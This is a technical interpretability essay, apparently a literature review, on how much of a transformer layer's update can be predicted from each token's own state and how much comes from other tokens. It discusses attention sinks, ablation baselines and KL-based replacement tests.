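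Only the attention weight on the sink can still vary much. Part of the sink's attention score is the same for every reading token. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced this part to a learned constant in the query, which matches the first position's large coordinates. The rest of the score depends on the reading token, and the weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. The sink therefore adds a vector with a fixed direction and a varying length. If the weight is also steady, a tokenwise map can reproduce this vector by adding a constant.

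The added vector is often short as well. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over repeated passes, states the relevant bound. If $o_i$ is now a head's output and $v_j$ the value vector of token $j$, then

$$\|o_i\|\le\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\|v_j\|$$

Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and the rest on tokens with value vectors of length 1. Its output has length at most $0.9\times0.05+0.1=0.145$. The head therefore does almost nothing, and its attention weights overstate how much it takes from other tokens.

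But the sink's weight can matter even when its vector doesn't. If the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the total weight on the remaining tokens doubles, and so does their contribution if their relative weights stay the same. Deleting the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to one would hide this change, so it is better to keep the model's weights and report the token's own term, the sink's term and everything else separately. The sink's term should then be compared with its average over many texts, since only deviations from that average can carry context. Researchers should also say whether they used a start token, given how much it changed the result in Mistral.

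### When attention's output resembles the token's own value

In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that attention partly duplicates tokenwise work. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each attention head's output at a token tended to point in a similar direction to that token's own value vector. The average cosine similarity between the two rose with depth. Zhai attributes this to two other patterns measured in the same model: heads gave fairly high weight to the token's own position, and the value vectors within a text tended to be positively correlated.

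Zhai argues that this wastes attention's capacity, because the residual stream already passes the token's own information to the MLP. Exclusive Self Attention removes it by subtracting the part of a head's output $y_i$ that lies along the token's own value vector $v_i$:

$$z_i=y_i-\frac{y_i\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}\,v_i$$

The result $z_i$ is at right angles to $v_i$. At the first position, where $y_1=v_1$, nothing is left, so attention writes nothing there.

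Zhai trained models of three sizes with and without this change, each on about 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose at every size:

| Model size | Standard attention | Exclusive Self Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.22% | 53.48% |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16% | 57.19% |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06% | 59.42% |

Some benchmarks got worse. For example, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 65.5% to 62.3% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Training and validation loss give stronger evidence, since they improved at all three model sizes and at four learning rates. The improvement was larger for longer texts, up to the maximum of 16,384 tokens.

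Exclusive Self Attention also gives each head a built-in sink, because weight on the token's own position no longer adds anything along $v_i$. Models using it still outperformed those with standard attention when Zhai added learned sink tokens to both, so the built-in sink is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

These results show that a model can do without the component along $v_i$ if it trains without it from the start. They don't show the effect of removing parallel components from a model that has already learned to use them.

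They also don't show that this component came from the token itself. Writing $y_i$ as a weighted sum of value vectors gives the coefficient that Zhai subtracts:

$$\frac{y_i\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}=\alpha_{ii}+\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\frac{v_j\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}$$

Suppose all value vectors have the same length and a pairwise cosine of 0.25, and a head puts 10% of its attention weight on the current token. The coefficient is then $0.1+0.9\times0.25=0.325$, and about 70% of it comes from other tokens.

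A head's output would resemble the token's own value vector even if the head had no preference for its own position. If the head spread its weight evenly over a long text, its output would be close to the average value vector. If the value vectors had pairwise cosines of $c$, the output's cosine with each token's own value vector would be about $\sqrt c$, or 0.5 when $c$ is 0.25. Comparing $y_i$ with value vectors from other positions and other texts can show how much of the resemblance is specific to the token.

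A tokenwise map could often predict much of attention's output along the token's own value vector $v_i$, even though the head draws that output largely from other tokens. This is possible because those tokens supply something that $v_i$ also contains. Projecting out $v_i$ therefore removes some contributions from other tokens, so the perpendicular part is an incomplete measure of context.

The vectors that heads read from other tokens may need little context. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu et al., 2026) reports that models improve when deeper layers use value vectors that preserve the original token and take no context from the residual stream. A head in such a layer still moves information between positions, so its output is not token-local, but the vector it reads from each position depends only on the identity of the token there.

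### Derivatives with respect to each token

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. For a layer update,

$$J_{j\to i}=\frac{\partial\Delta_i}{\partial h_j}$$

gives the effect of token $j$'s incoming state on token $i$'s update, with all other incoming states held fixed. When $j$ and $i$ differ, it measures the cross-token effect of a very small change. In a decoder it is zero if $j$ comes after $i$.

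Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compared these matrices across tokens and layers in more than 30 models. A singular value decomposition $J=USV^\top$ lists the input directions to which the update responds most strongly (the columns of $V$), the output directions it moves in (the columns of $U$) and the strength of each response (the diagonal of $S$). They took the leading $K$ directions $U'_K$ and $V'_K$ of a second Jacobian and measured how well these fit the first:

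$$\text{coupling}=1-\frac{\big\|U_K'^{\top}JV'_K-S_K\big\|_F}{\sum_{k\le K}s_k}$$

Here $S_K$ contains the $K$ largest singular values $s_k$ of $J$. The coupling is 1 if both matrices have the same leading directions in the same order.

Own-token Jacobians, $J_{i\to i}$, were strongly coupled across tokens. Context Jacobians were also coupled, but the strength of the coupling depended on the pair of tokens. Untrained models generally didn't show this pattern, and in two large Pythia models the coupling between layers grew during training.

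Strong coupling means that, across tokens, the update responds most to roughly the same kinds of change in a token's own state. This makes it more plausible that one linear map could work for many tokens, at least for these leading directions. The coupling of the context Jacobians varies, which suggests that no single matrix describes how other tokens affect an update.

Coupling does not measure how large the cross-token effect is. Multiplying a Jacobian by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the score stays the same. A layer's context Jacobians could be weakly coupled because context hardly matters, or because it matters a great deal but in a different way for each pair. To compare sizes, one could multiply each Jacobian by a realistic change in the state, such as the difference between the states of two words that would both fit the sentence, and measure the length of the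 resulting vector.

The own-token Jacobian also depends on other tokens. A token's state determines its query, so changing the state can shift attention from one earlier token to another, and the effect of that shift depends on what those tokens contain.

Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradients ignore the size of the input vector itself. In models that normalise states before reading them, this problem takes an extreme form. Making $h_j$ 1% longer does not change its normalised version, so token $i$'s update stays the same. The derivative in that direction is therefore zero (apart from a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero):

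$$J_{j\to i}\,h_j=0\qquad\text{for }j\neq i$$

In a parallel block, such as those in Pythia, this also holds for $j=i$. So multiplying a Jacobian by a token's state does not give that token's contribution to the update. In their theoretical discussion, Aubry and colleagues use such a product to approximate the next state as $(I+J_{i\to i})h_i$, which predicts no update in Pythia.

Golden's frozen matrices avoid this problem, because a frozen normalisation factor can't cancel a change in the state's length. But like the split by token, they don't show how the output would change if the context were different.

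The effect of a small change can also be a poor predictor of the effect of a large one. If a head puts 99.9% of its weight on one token, its output $a_i$ is almost equal to that token's term $Mn_j$. The second term in the formula for $\delta a_i$ is then close to zero, so a slight change in the score has almost no effect. But replacing the token could shift the attention to other tokens and change the output greatly.

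### Changing the context around a fixed word

The most direct approach is to change the other words in the text. *On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models*, the follow-up to Yoo's paper, keeps a target token fixed and varies the words around it, using words from different semantic categories. It finds that context differences are more concentrated in the remainder than in the full update. Permutation tests, which compare a result with what shuffled labels would give, supported this finding.

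The paper also added the remainder's direction for a category to the model's states. Where the experiment had isolated the context signal cleanly, this shifted the output towards that category, and larger added vectors shifted it further. Directions taken from the full update were less precise and sometimes had the opposite effect. This difference is evidence that subtracting the tokenwise prediction removes something unrelated to the change of context. A map that predicted no change couldn't have produced the difference, because the remainder would then equal the full update. But the target token is the same in every version, so subtracting its average update might work just as well and would be a useful baseline.

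Fixing the target *token* is not the same as fixing its incoming *state*. From the second layer onwards, the state already contains what earlier layers read from the changed words. Write $\Delta_i(h_i,C)$ for the update when the target's state is $h_i$ and the other positions' states are $C$, and mark the states from the changed text with a star. The total change in the update has two parts:

$$\Delta_i(h_i^*,C^*)-\Delta_i(h_i,C)=\underbrace{\Delta_i(h_i^*,C^*)-\Delta_i(h_i,C^*)}_{\text{through the target's own state}}+\underbrace{\Delta_i(h_i,C^*)-\Delta_i(h_i,C)}_{\text{cross-token effect}}$$

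The remainder can also include the change through the target's own state, if that change is nonlinear and the tokenwise map can't represent it. So finding context differences concentrated in the remainder doesn't prove that this layer read them from other tokens. An earlier layer may have read them, and the current layer may have then processed the result in a way the map can't represent.

If only the other states change, the tokenwise prediction stays the same, because its input does. The remainders $r_i$ and $r_i^*$ in the two runs then differ by exactly the cross-token effect:

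$$r_i^*-r_i=\Delta_i(h_i,C^*)-\Delta_i(h_i,C)$$

With any tokenwise map, even a useless one, all the variation is in the remainder when the state is fixed. The informative result is therefore how large that variation is compared with the update and with the remainder.

A researcher can measure it for one layer as follows:

1. Choose two texts with the same number of tokens and the same target token at the same position. Change only words before the target.
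2. Run the model on both texts and save every state that enters the layer.
3. Combine the target's state from the first text with the earlier positions' states from the second.
4. Run the layer once on this combination and once on the original states, and subtract the two updates at the target position.
5. Repeat with many replacement texts and many targets, and report the length of the difference relative to the original update.

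Two checks catch common mistakes in the code. In a decoder, changing a word after the target must not affect the target's update, and if the target is the first token, changing any other word must not affect it either. In a parallel block, any difference in the update comes entirely from attention, while in a serial block it also includes the MLP's response to the change in attention's output.

When the same state is placed in two independently chosen contexts, half the average squared length of the difference between its updates equals the variance of the update across contexts. A tokenwise map gives only one output for each state, so its average squared error on such combinations of state and context can't be lower than this variance. If the measured remainder is far larger, most of it comes from an imperfect fit or a function class that is too restricted.

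This limit does not apply to ordinary text, where a tokenwise map can do better. The target's state normally contains traces of the words before it, so contexts that lead to almost the same state tend to resemble one another, and the update varies less among them. Step 3 instead puts that state beside words that could not have produced it. Swapping in arbitrary text therefore tests whether a layer is local by computation, and usually makes it look less local by prediction than it is.

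The mismatch is smaller when the replacement context leaves the target's state almost unchanged. A simple way to arrange this is to collect many texts containing the target token, pair those whose states at the target are close, and swap only the earlier positions within each pair. The cross-token effect can then be plotted against the distance between the two states. If the effect shrinks as the states get closer, the state already contains much of what the layer would read from the other tokens. If it stays large even for the closest pairs, the layer is probably adding information that a tokenwise map could not have predicted.

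Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what subsequent layers computed at the later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. In individual examples with Llama 3.1 8B, they also found that replacing one token's state with an average state in the second half had little effect on the answer.

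For these prompts, the answer seems to depend little on what later layers take from other tokens. Their updates may still not be token-local, because an attention head may use what the first half of the layers wrote at earlier positions, or add context that the answer doesn't need. Both experiments also let the change pass through several layers, so they can't measure the cross-token effect of any single layer.

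## Measuring nonlinear effects and dividing the remainder

Yoo doesn't determine whether the remainder comes from other tokens or from nonlinear computation on the token's own state. If most of it is nonlinear tokenwise computation, a better map would remove it, and tools that study one position at a time could still describe the layer. If most of it comes from other tokens, a better map may not help.

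### Splitting the remainder in two

Let $m(h)$ be the average update over all tokens whose incoming state is $h$, and let $u(h)=T(h)-h$ be the tokenwise update, as before. Adding and subtracting $m(h)$ divides the remainder:

$$r=\big(\Delta-m(h)\big)+\big(m(h)-u(h)\big)$$

The first bracket is the *unpredictable part*, which no tokenwise map can reduce because such a map makes only one prediction for each state. The second bracket is the *fitting error*, the gap between the best possible tokenwise prediction and the fitted map's prediction.

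On text that played no role in the fit, the average squared lengths add up:

$$E\|r\|^2=E\|\Delta-m(h)\|^2+E\|m(h)-u(h)\|^2$$

This holds because, for any given state, the fitting error is a fixed vector and the unpredictable part averages to zero, so their dot product also averages to zero.

The fitting error has two causes. The function class may not contain $m(h)$, and a fit to limited data won't find the best map in the class. A richer class reduces the first problem but often makes the second worse, which may be why Yoo's small MLPs had larger errors than linear maps in two of three regimes. Reducing either source of error doesn't change the unpredictable part.

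Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number $x$, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The MLP adds $x^2$. Attention adds $2x+c$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, depending on an earlier word that can't be inferred from $x$. The best linear map predicts $2x+1$ and leaves a remainder of $(x^2-1)+c$. The average square of this remainder is 3, of which 2 is fitting error that a quadratic map would remove and 1 is unpredictable from $x$.

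In this example, attention's output has an average square of 5, of which only 1 is unpredictable. Attention may have read all of its output from other tokens, but if earlier layers had already read the same words, the $2x$ is attributed to the tokenwise map. The unpredictable part can therefore greatly understate what attention does.

Erdogan and colleagues' linear replacements for attention in Mistral-7B suggest that this happens in real models. Deleting 16 attention layers reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ from 83.8% to 49.8%, but replacing 16 layers with fitted linear maps of each token's own input kept it at 76.7%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the linear maps recovered much less. Accuracy was 33.0% with the maps, 24.9% after deletion and 65.3% for the intact model. Layers were selected differently for deletion and replacement, so the comparison is rough.

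### With an unrestricted map, almost every layer is local

In theory, the unpredictable part is exactly zero in nearly every layer of a standard transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a last-token state almost surely identifies its prompt. Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so every state is the last-token state of the text up to that point. The state therefore identifies that text, which determines the update. Then $m(h)=\Delta$, and the entire remainder counts as fitting error, including everything that attention brought in from other tokens.

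The proof relies on the smoothness of the network. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their states is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random initialisation has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, then show that gradient descent doesn't move a model into that set. Two prompts produce the same state only through deliberate choices, such as giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

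The first layer is the exception because its input is only the embedding. For this layer, $m(h)$ is the average update over all occurrences of a token (at the same position, if the embedding encodes position), which a researcher can estimate directly for common tokens.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect tokenwise map exists in later layers, but not that anyone could find it. In the example above, suppose the sixth decimal digit of $x$ is even whenever $c=+1$ and odd whenever $c=-1$. An unrestricted map could recover $c$ from that digit, so the unpredictable part would be zero. Adding noise of about 0.001 to $x$ would obscure that digit, and the unpredictable part would return to nearly 1.

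A real map of this kind would have to reconstruct the text from one vector and then compute what attention does with it. Nikolaou and colleagues' text reconstruction algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. But it recovers one token at a time using the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the states at all positions, and it too says that a single correct answer exists but is difficult to compute efficiently.

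*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with the same last-token state in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, either at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced some collisions, mostly in deeper layers. For the prompt pairs that were hardest to tell apart, separation also shrank as the context grew.

Defining $m$ as the average update given the state with a fixed amount of random noise added makes the split meaningful again. The unpredictable part is then zero without noise and grows towards the total variance of the update as the noise increases. Limiting the function class and the amount of data has a similar effect. A statement that "40% of the remainder is unpredictable from the state" is therefore incomplete without the noise level, or the function class and sample size.

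### How nonlinear trained MLPs are

An MLP reads only one position, so any part of its output that a linear map of its input fails to predict is fitting error. Whipp measured this error for all 12 MLPs in each of three small models, using exact least-squares fits and held-out tokens. In GPT-2, the linear map explained between 22% of the output variance, in the ninth MLP, and over 99%, in the third. In Pythia-160M, it explained 45% in the second MLP and 99% in the last. Fits on a novel and on a book of mathematical puzzles gave nearly the same profile across layers as fits on Wikipedia, with correlations of at least 0.95.

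The next table shows how much perplexity rose when Balogh replaced single MLPs with linear maps. The last column is the number of tokens used for each fit (10,000) divided by the model's width.

| Model | MLPs tested | Smallest increase | Largest increase | Fitting tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | All but the first | 1.6% | 12.3% | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | All 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 7.8 |
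| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 117.9% | 13.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 3.1% | 28.6% | 9.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 31.7% | 4.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | All 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% | 3.9 |

Replacing a single MLP in the GPT-2 models does little harm to performance in most cases. Balogh describes replacing the first MLP of GPT-2 Medium as catastrophic but gives no figure. Replacing an MLP generally harms performance more in the Pythia models.

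Replacing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B raised perplexity by 513%, but this increase may be largely an artefact of the fit. That MLP receives the same vector every time a given token occurs, so the 10,000 fitting tokens supply perhaps only two or three thousand distinct inputs, one for each distinct token. A least-squares fit is most unstable when the number of distinct inputs is close to the number of dimensions, and Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions. In the narrower Pythia models, replacing the first MLP raised perplexity by only 10% to 27%. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem, because position vectors and attention make the MLP's inputs differ between occurrences of a token. Refitting on several hundred thousand tokens would test this explanation.

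Too little data can't explain the whole difference between the two families, since Pythia-160M had the most fitting tokens per dimension and still reached 117.9%. Balogh suggests that the block layout is responsible, because attention in GPT-2's serial blocks has already combined information across tokens before the MLP runs, whereas Pythia's parallel MLPs must do more of the nonlinear computation. But Whipp's third model, llama-160m, is also serial, and a linear map explained only 37% to 59% of the variance in nine of its 12 MLPs. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in position encoding and training data.

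### Whether the token determines the need for nonlinearity

Balogh's results are strong evidence against the idea that particular tokens always need the full MLP, which would let a table of tokens account for much of the fitting error. The list of 221 such tokens from one set of Wikipedia articles hardly carried over to another (correlation 0.041). Of the 149 that appeared in the second set, only 47 still met the threshold, and for 40 the linear map gave better predictions than the MLP. In a separate test, 13 features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the loss that the linear map caused.

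Balogh also trained a simple classifier, or gate, to predict from the MLP's input whether the linear map would be good enough at a given position. A second gate saw only the token's embedding, and a third saw only the "context" component, which is the input minus the embedding. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Full input | Embedding only | Context only |
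|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| Thirteenth | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| Last | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

Context alone matches the full gate, but this is weak evidence because the full gate is only slightly better than chance. The embedding does clearly worse only in the last layer, and even there another gate, labelled "token type", scored 0.607. The context component also includes what earlier layers computed from the token itself, so it isn't purely context. The token list did not carry over to new text, which is better evidence that the need for nonlinearity, and therefore the MLP's fitting error, depends on context.

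### Why a more flexible map may not help

Making the map more flexible until the error stops falling may not separate the two parts, because the remaining error can still include nonlinear effects of the token itself. In experiments on single MLPs, Whipp trained two-layer networks with a quarter or less of the original MLP's parameters to imitate two MLPs in GPT-2 and two in llama-160m. In all four cases, these networks recovered only about an eighth of the variance that the linear map had missed. Adding products of input features to the linear map usually explained less than one additional percentage point of variance. The error had nearly stopped falling, but none of it came from other tokens, because an MLP processes each token separately.

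In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the part of GPT-2 Small's MLP output that a linear map missed. The polynomials used the input's 50 leading principal components and were tested on the 10% of tokens with the largest errors. On held-out tokens, they explained at most 6% of the variance in the tenth layer and 26% in the last. Grouping similar tokens and fitting each group separately didn't help, which is a reason for caution about local maps like Yoo's.

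Balogh's explanation is that some neurons act like switches, which smooth curves approximate poorly. In the last layer, one neuron was active at 95% of the positions where none of seven other neurons was active, but at only 0.5% of those where all seven were. The MLP's output vector was 2.8 times as long when none of the seven was active as when all of them were.

By contrast, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) reported that quadratic functions explained over 95% of the output variance in the networks studied. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 95% includes the linear part and is measured over all inputs. If a linear map already explained 93% of the variance, a quadratic one that reached 95% would explain less than a third of the remaining 7%.

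### A two-by-two test

A researcher can use the model's own MLP instead of approximating it, and can therefore compare the two explanations by running a layer in four versions. Attention either works normally or keeps only the term that each head reads from the token's own position. The MLP is either the true one or its best linear approximation. Each version's score is the average squared distance between its update and the true update on held-out text.

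The table shows constructed scores, scaled so that the crudest version has an error of 1.

| | Linear MLP | True MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Own-token attention | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Full attention | 0.40 | 0 |

Restoring the other tokens first reduces the crudest version's error from 1.00 to 0.40, so they account for 0.60. Restoring the true MLP first reduces the error to 0.70, and restoring the other tokens then reduces it to zero, so in this order they account for 0.70. The average over the two orders is 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for the MLP's nonlinearity. Game theorists call this kind of average the Shapley value, and the shares it assigns always add up to the total.

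The scores should be squared errors. Suppose the missing context and the missing nonlinearity cause perpendicular errors of length 0.8 and 0.6, which combine into an error of length 1. Adding context from other tokens would reduce the length of the error by 0.4 if done before adding the nonlinearity and by 0.8 if done after, but it would reduce the squared length by 0.64 in either order.

*Jump to Conclusions* reports an earlier, related test. In a 24-layer GPT-2, it replaced either the attention, the MLPs or the normalisation steps with linear maps of each token's own vector, from a given layer to the end of the model. Replacing attention harmed next-token predictions least. A fitted linear map keeps the predictable part of attention's output, which own-token attention would lose, so this result may not mean that nonlinearity matters more than other tokens in those layers. The paper suggests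 that replacing the MLPs or normalisation may gradually disrupt the attention that still runs normally.

### What parallel blocks simplify

In a parallel block, the two approximations cause separate errors that simply add. Write $e_a$ for what attention loses without the other tokens, and $e_m$ for the true MLP output minus the linear one. The error of the crudest version is then

$$E\|e_a+e_m\|^2=E\|e_a\|^2+E\|e_m\|^2+2E(e_a\cdot e_m)$$

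With the constructed scores, this is $1.00=0.70+0.40-0.10$. The result depends on the order only because the two errors point in slightly opposite directions on average. The Shapley value divides the $-0.10$ equally between them. In Pythia, a researcher can also fit a tokenwise map to the attention output alone, which keeps the MLP's nonlinearity out of the remainder.

In a serial block, removing other tokens also changes the MLP's input, and some of the computation may need both context and nonlinearity. As an extreme example, suppose the MLP outputs the product $xc$, where $x$ comes from the token's own state and attention supplies $c$ from an earlier word. As before, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The best linear MLP predicts zero, with an error of 1. The true MLP has the same error without the earlier word if attention supplies zero in place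 of $c$. Restoring other tokens therefore reduces the error by 0 if they are restored before the nonlinearity, and by 1 if they are restored after it. The Shapley value is the average, 0.5, which is misleading because neither contributes anything without the other. A report on a serial model should therefore give the results for both orders.

In serial blocks, the linear MLP can be fitted to the inputs it receives with either full attention or own-token attention. A map fitted to full-attention inputs may fail on own-token inputs simply because they differ from the ones used for fitting. Researchers should state which inputs they used, and ideally report results for both.

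### How removing other tokens biases the answer

"Own-token attention" can also mean several things, depending on what replaces the contribution from other positions. Dropping those terms sets their contribution to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model component. The contribution from other tokens usually includes a large constant part that a tokenwise map can reproduce, such as what heads read from attention sinks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for whole attention heads, that replacing an output with zero removes both its average and its variation, while replacing it with its average removes only the variation.

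Suppose that the 0.70 in the two-by-two table consists of a constant vector with squared length 0.50 and variation of 0.20 around it, of which the token's own state predicts 0.12. In a parallel block, the choice of replacement then has a large effect:

| Replacement for what other tokens contribute | Error with true MLP | Share of total error due to other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.70 | 65% |
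| Contribution taken from a random text | 0.40 | 50% |
| Average contribution | 0.20 | 30% |
| Best prediction from the token's own state | 0.08 | 17% |

Using a random text as the replacement gives twice the error of using the average, because the true contribution and its replacement both vary. The last row corresponds to the unpredictable part in the formal split, and for that row the order of restoration no longer matters. All four rows describe the same layer. Zero is the right replacement for measuring how much attention takes from other positions, while the last row measures how much of the remainder no tokenwise map could remove.

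Masking the other tokens before the softmax causes a different bias, because the remaining weights must still sum to one. Suppose a head puts 90% of its weight on a sink, 5% on the current token and 5% on the rest. Value vectors at sinks are typically close to zero, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that, with the sink at position 0, the head's output is then approximately

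$$(1-\alpha_{i0})\sum_{j\ge1}\tilde\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

where the weights $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ are rescaled to sum to one without the sink. The factor in front works like a volume control, here set to 0.1. Masking everything except the current token raises that token's weight from 0.05 to 1, which makes its contribution 20 times as large. The resulting error would count as an effect of other tokens, although the head originally contributed very little. Masking only the tokens that are neither the current token nor the sink would leave the weight at about 0.053.

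If a researcher scores the four versions by their effect on the model's output instead of the update vector, even the average may not be neutral. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared replacements for attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model had to complete with the right name. They also searched for the constant that harmed the output least. For the median component, this constant caused 11% of the harm from zero, 18% of the harm from the component's value on a random text and 33% of the harm from its average. They attribute the excess harm, which makes a component look more important than it is, to "spoofing", in which the replacement gives later layers false information as well as removing the true information.

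## Testing which part of an update the output depends on

The length and angle of a remainder don't show whether the output depends on it, because a large remainder may have little effect on later layers and a small one may change the next-token prediction. So Yoo also measured how the output changes when the remainder is removed, and concluded that "functionally significant computation" is concentrated in it. The measurements support the weaker claim that longer remainders usually affect the output more than shorter ones.

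### The replacement test

The test runs the model normally up to a chosen layer, puts the tokenwise prediction $T(h)$ in place of the true next state $h'$, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Because $T(h)=h'-r$, this amounts to subtracting the remainder. If $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the new one, the KL divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

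This measure is zero when the replacement leaves the prediction unchanged. It compares the edited model's prediction with the original model's rather than with the actual text, so it also counts changes that improve the prediction.

Yoo compared the KL divergence with the relative error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the tokens by one quantity also sorts them by the other. With local maps of rank 64, the mean correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 in the four Pythia models, 0.865 in Mamba-370M, 0.605 in Mamba-130M and 0.321 in DistilGPT2. DistilGPT2 is the only serial transformer among them, but one six-layer model isn't enough to show that the layout caused the low correlation.

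Yoo also gives results by error regime, for local linear maps and for small MLPs:

| Regime | Error, linear | KL, linear | Correlation, linear | Error, MLP | KL, MLP | Correlation, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0.18 | 0.0006 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.0013 | 0.62 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.0027 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.0019 | 0.56 |
| High error | 0.62 | 0.0075 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.0025 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.0036 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.0019 | 0.73 |

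The pooled correlation of 0.82 for linear maps is weak evidence about individual tokens. If the three regimes were equally large and didn't overlap in either error or KL, the pooled correlation would be 0.89 even with no relation between error and KL within any regime. The two are clearly related within the low-error regime, where their correlation is 0.80. But in the high-error regime, where the remainders are longest, their length barely predicts their effect on the output.

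One possible reason is that some of these errors lie along the state. If a map for the last layer predicts the right direction but only 38% of the right length, its relative error is 0.62, yet the output hardly changes because the final normalisation removes differences in length.

The KL values are also surprisingly small. By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of 0.0036 nats means that the replacement shifted at most about 4 percentage points of probability between tokens on average. Balogh's linear replacements for single MLPs in Pythia-410M raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.25. The average increase in loss equals the average KL if the text follows the model's own probabilities.

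The paper says only that it averages the KL over tokens and samples. Yoo may have replaced states only at the eight sampled positions of each text but averaged over all positions, most of which the edit would barely affect. If the averages include only edited positions, they suggest that the output depends very little on the remainder.

### Longer perturbations change the output more

For a small perturbation, the KL divergence depends on length and direction in a simple way. If $\rho$ is the length of the perturbation and $e$ is a unit vector in its direction, then

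$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho^2\,e^\top G\,e$$

The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the output responds to each direction at that layer and on that text. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt across 11 models. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

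A high rank correlation between the length of the remainder and the KL can't show that the output is especially sensitive to the remainder. Suppose a model is equally sensitive in every direction. A remainder twice as long then produces four times the KL, so sorting tokens by the length of the remainder also sorts them by KL. The rank correlation is exactly 1, even though the remainder affects the output no more than any other vector of the same length.

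Yoo's averages fit this explanation well. For the linear maps, dividing the KL by the squared relative error gives 0.019, 0.015 and 0.020 in the low, middle and high regimes. The KL and the squared error both rise about twelvefold from the low regime to the high one. The calculation is rough because it uses averages and the formula may fail for errors this large, but it suggests that the direction of the remainder explains little of the rise in KL.

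In the high-error regime, the MLPs' remainders are nearly as long as those of the linear maps but cause only a third as much KL. Unless the two kinds of map were tested on different tokens, the remainder's direction must matter, and its importance depends on which map produced it.

The replacement test also removes only the remainder, never the tokenwise update, so it can't show that important computation is concentrated in one of them. If Yoo's cosines are right, the tokenwise update is usually much longer than the remainder, and removing it would probably do far more damage.

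### Perturbations of equal length

A fair test would apply perturbations of the same length $\rho=\|r\|$ in three directions at each token:

$$h'-r,\qquad h'-\rho\,\frac{u}{\|u\|},\qquad h'+\rho\,e$$

Here $u$ is the tokenwise update and $e$ is a random unit vector. The output is especially sensitive to the remainder if the first perturbation consistently produces a larger KL than the other two. Yoo doesn't report this comparison, and nobody seems to have published one for the remainder of a tokenwise map.

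A very similar comparison with sparse autoencoders, though, shows how much the result depends on the choice of random direction. An autoencoder's reconstruction of a state also leaves an error. Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's states with their reconstructions changed the output far more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, and researchers came to regard these errors as pathological.

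In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison using the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real states. The KL from these perturbations was generally close to that from the autoencoder's errors, although the gap varied by layer. So the errors had looked special mainly because the original random directions changed the output unusually little.

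A direction drawn uniformly at random is a weak control because the output barely responds to most directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation has no effect on the output. *FishBack* (2026) attributes this imbalance to the output distribution, which concentrates on a few plausible tokens. A remainder could therefore affect the output more than a random direction does just because it resembles ordinary differences between states.

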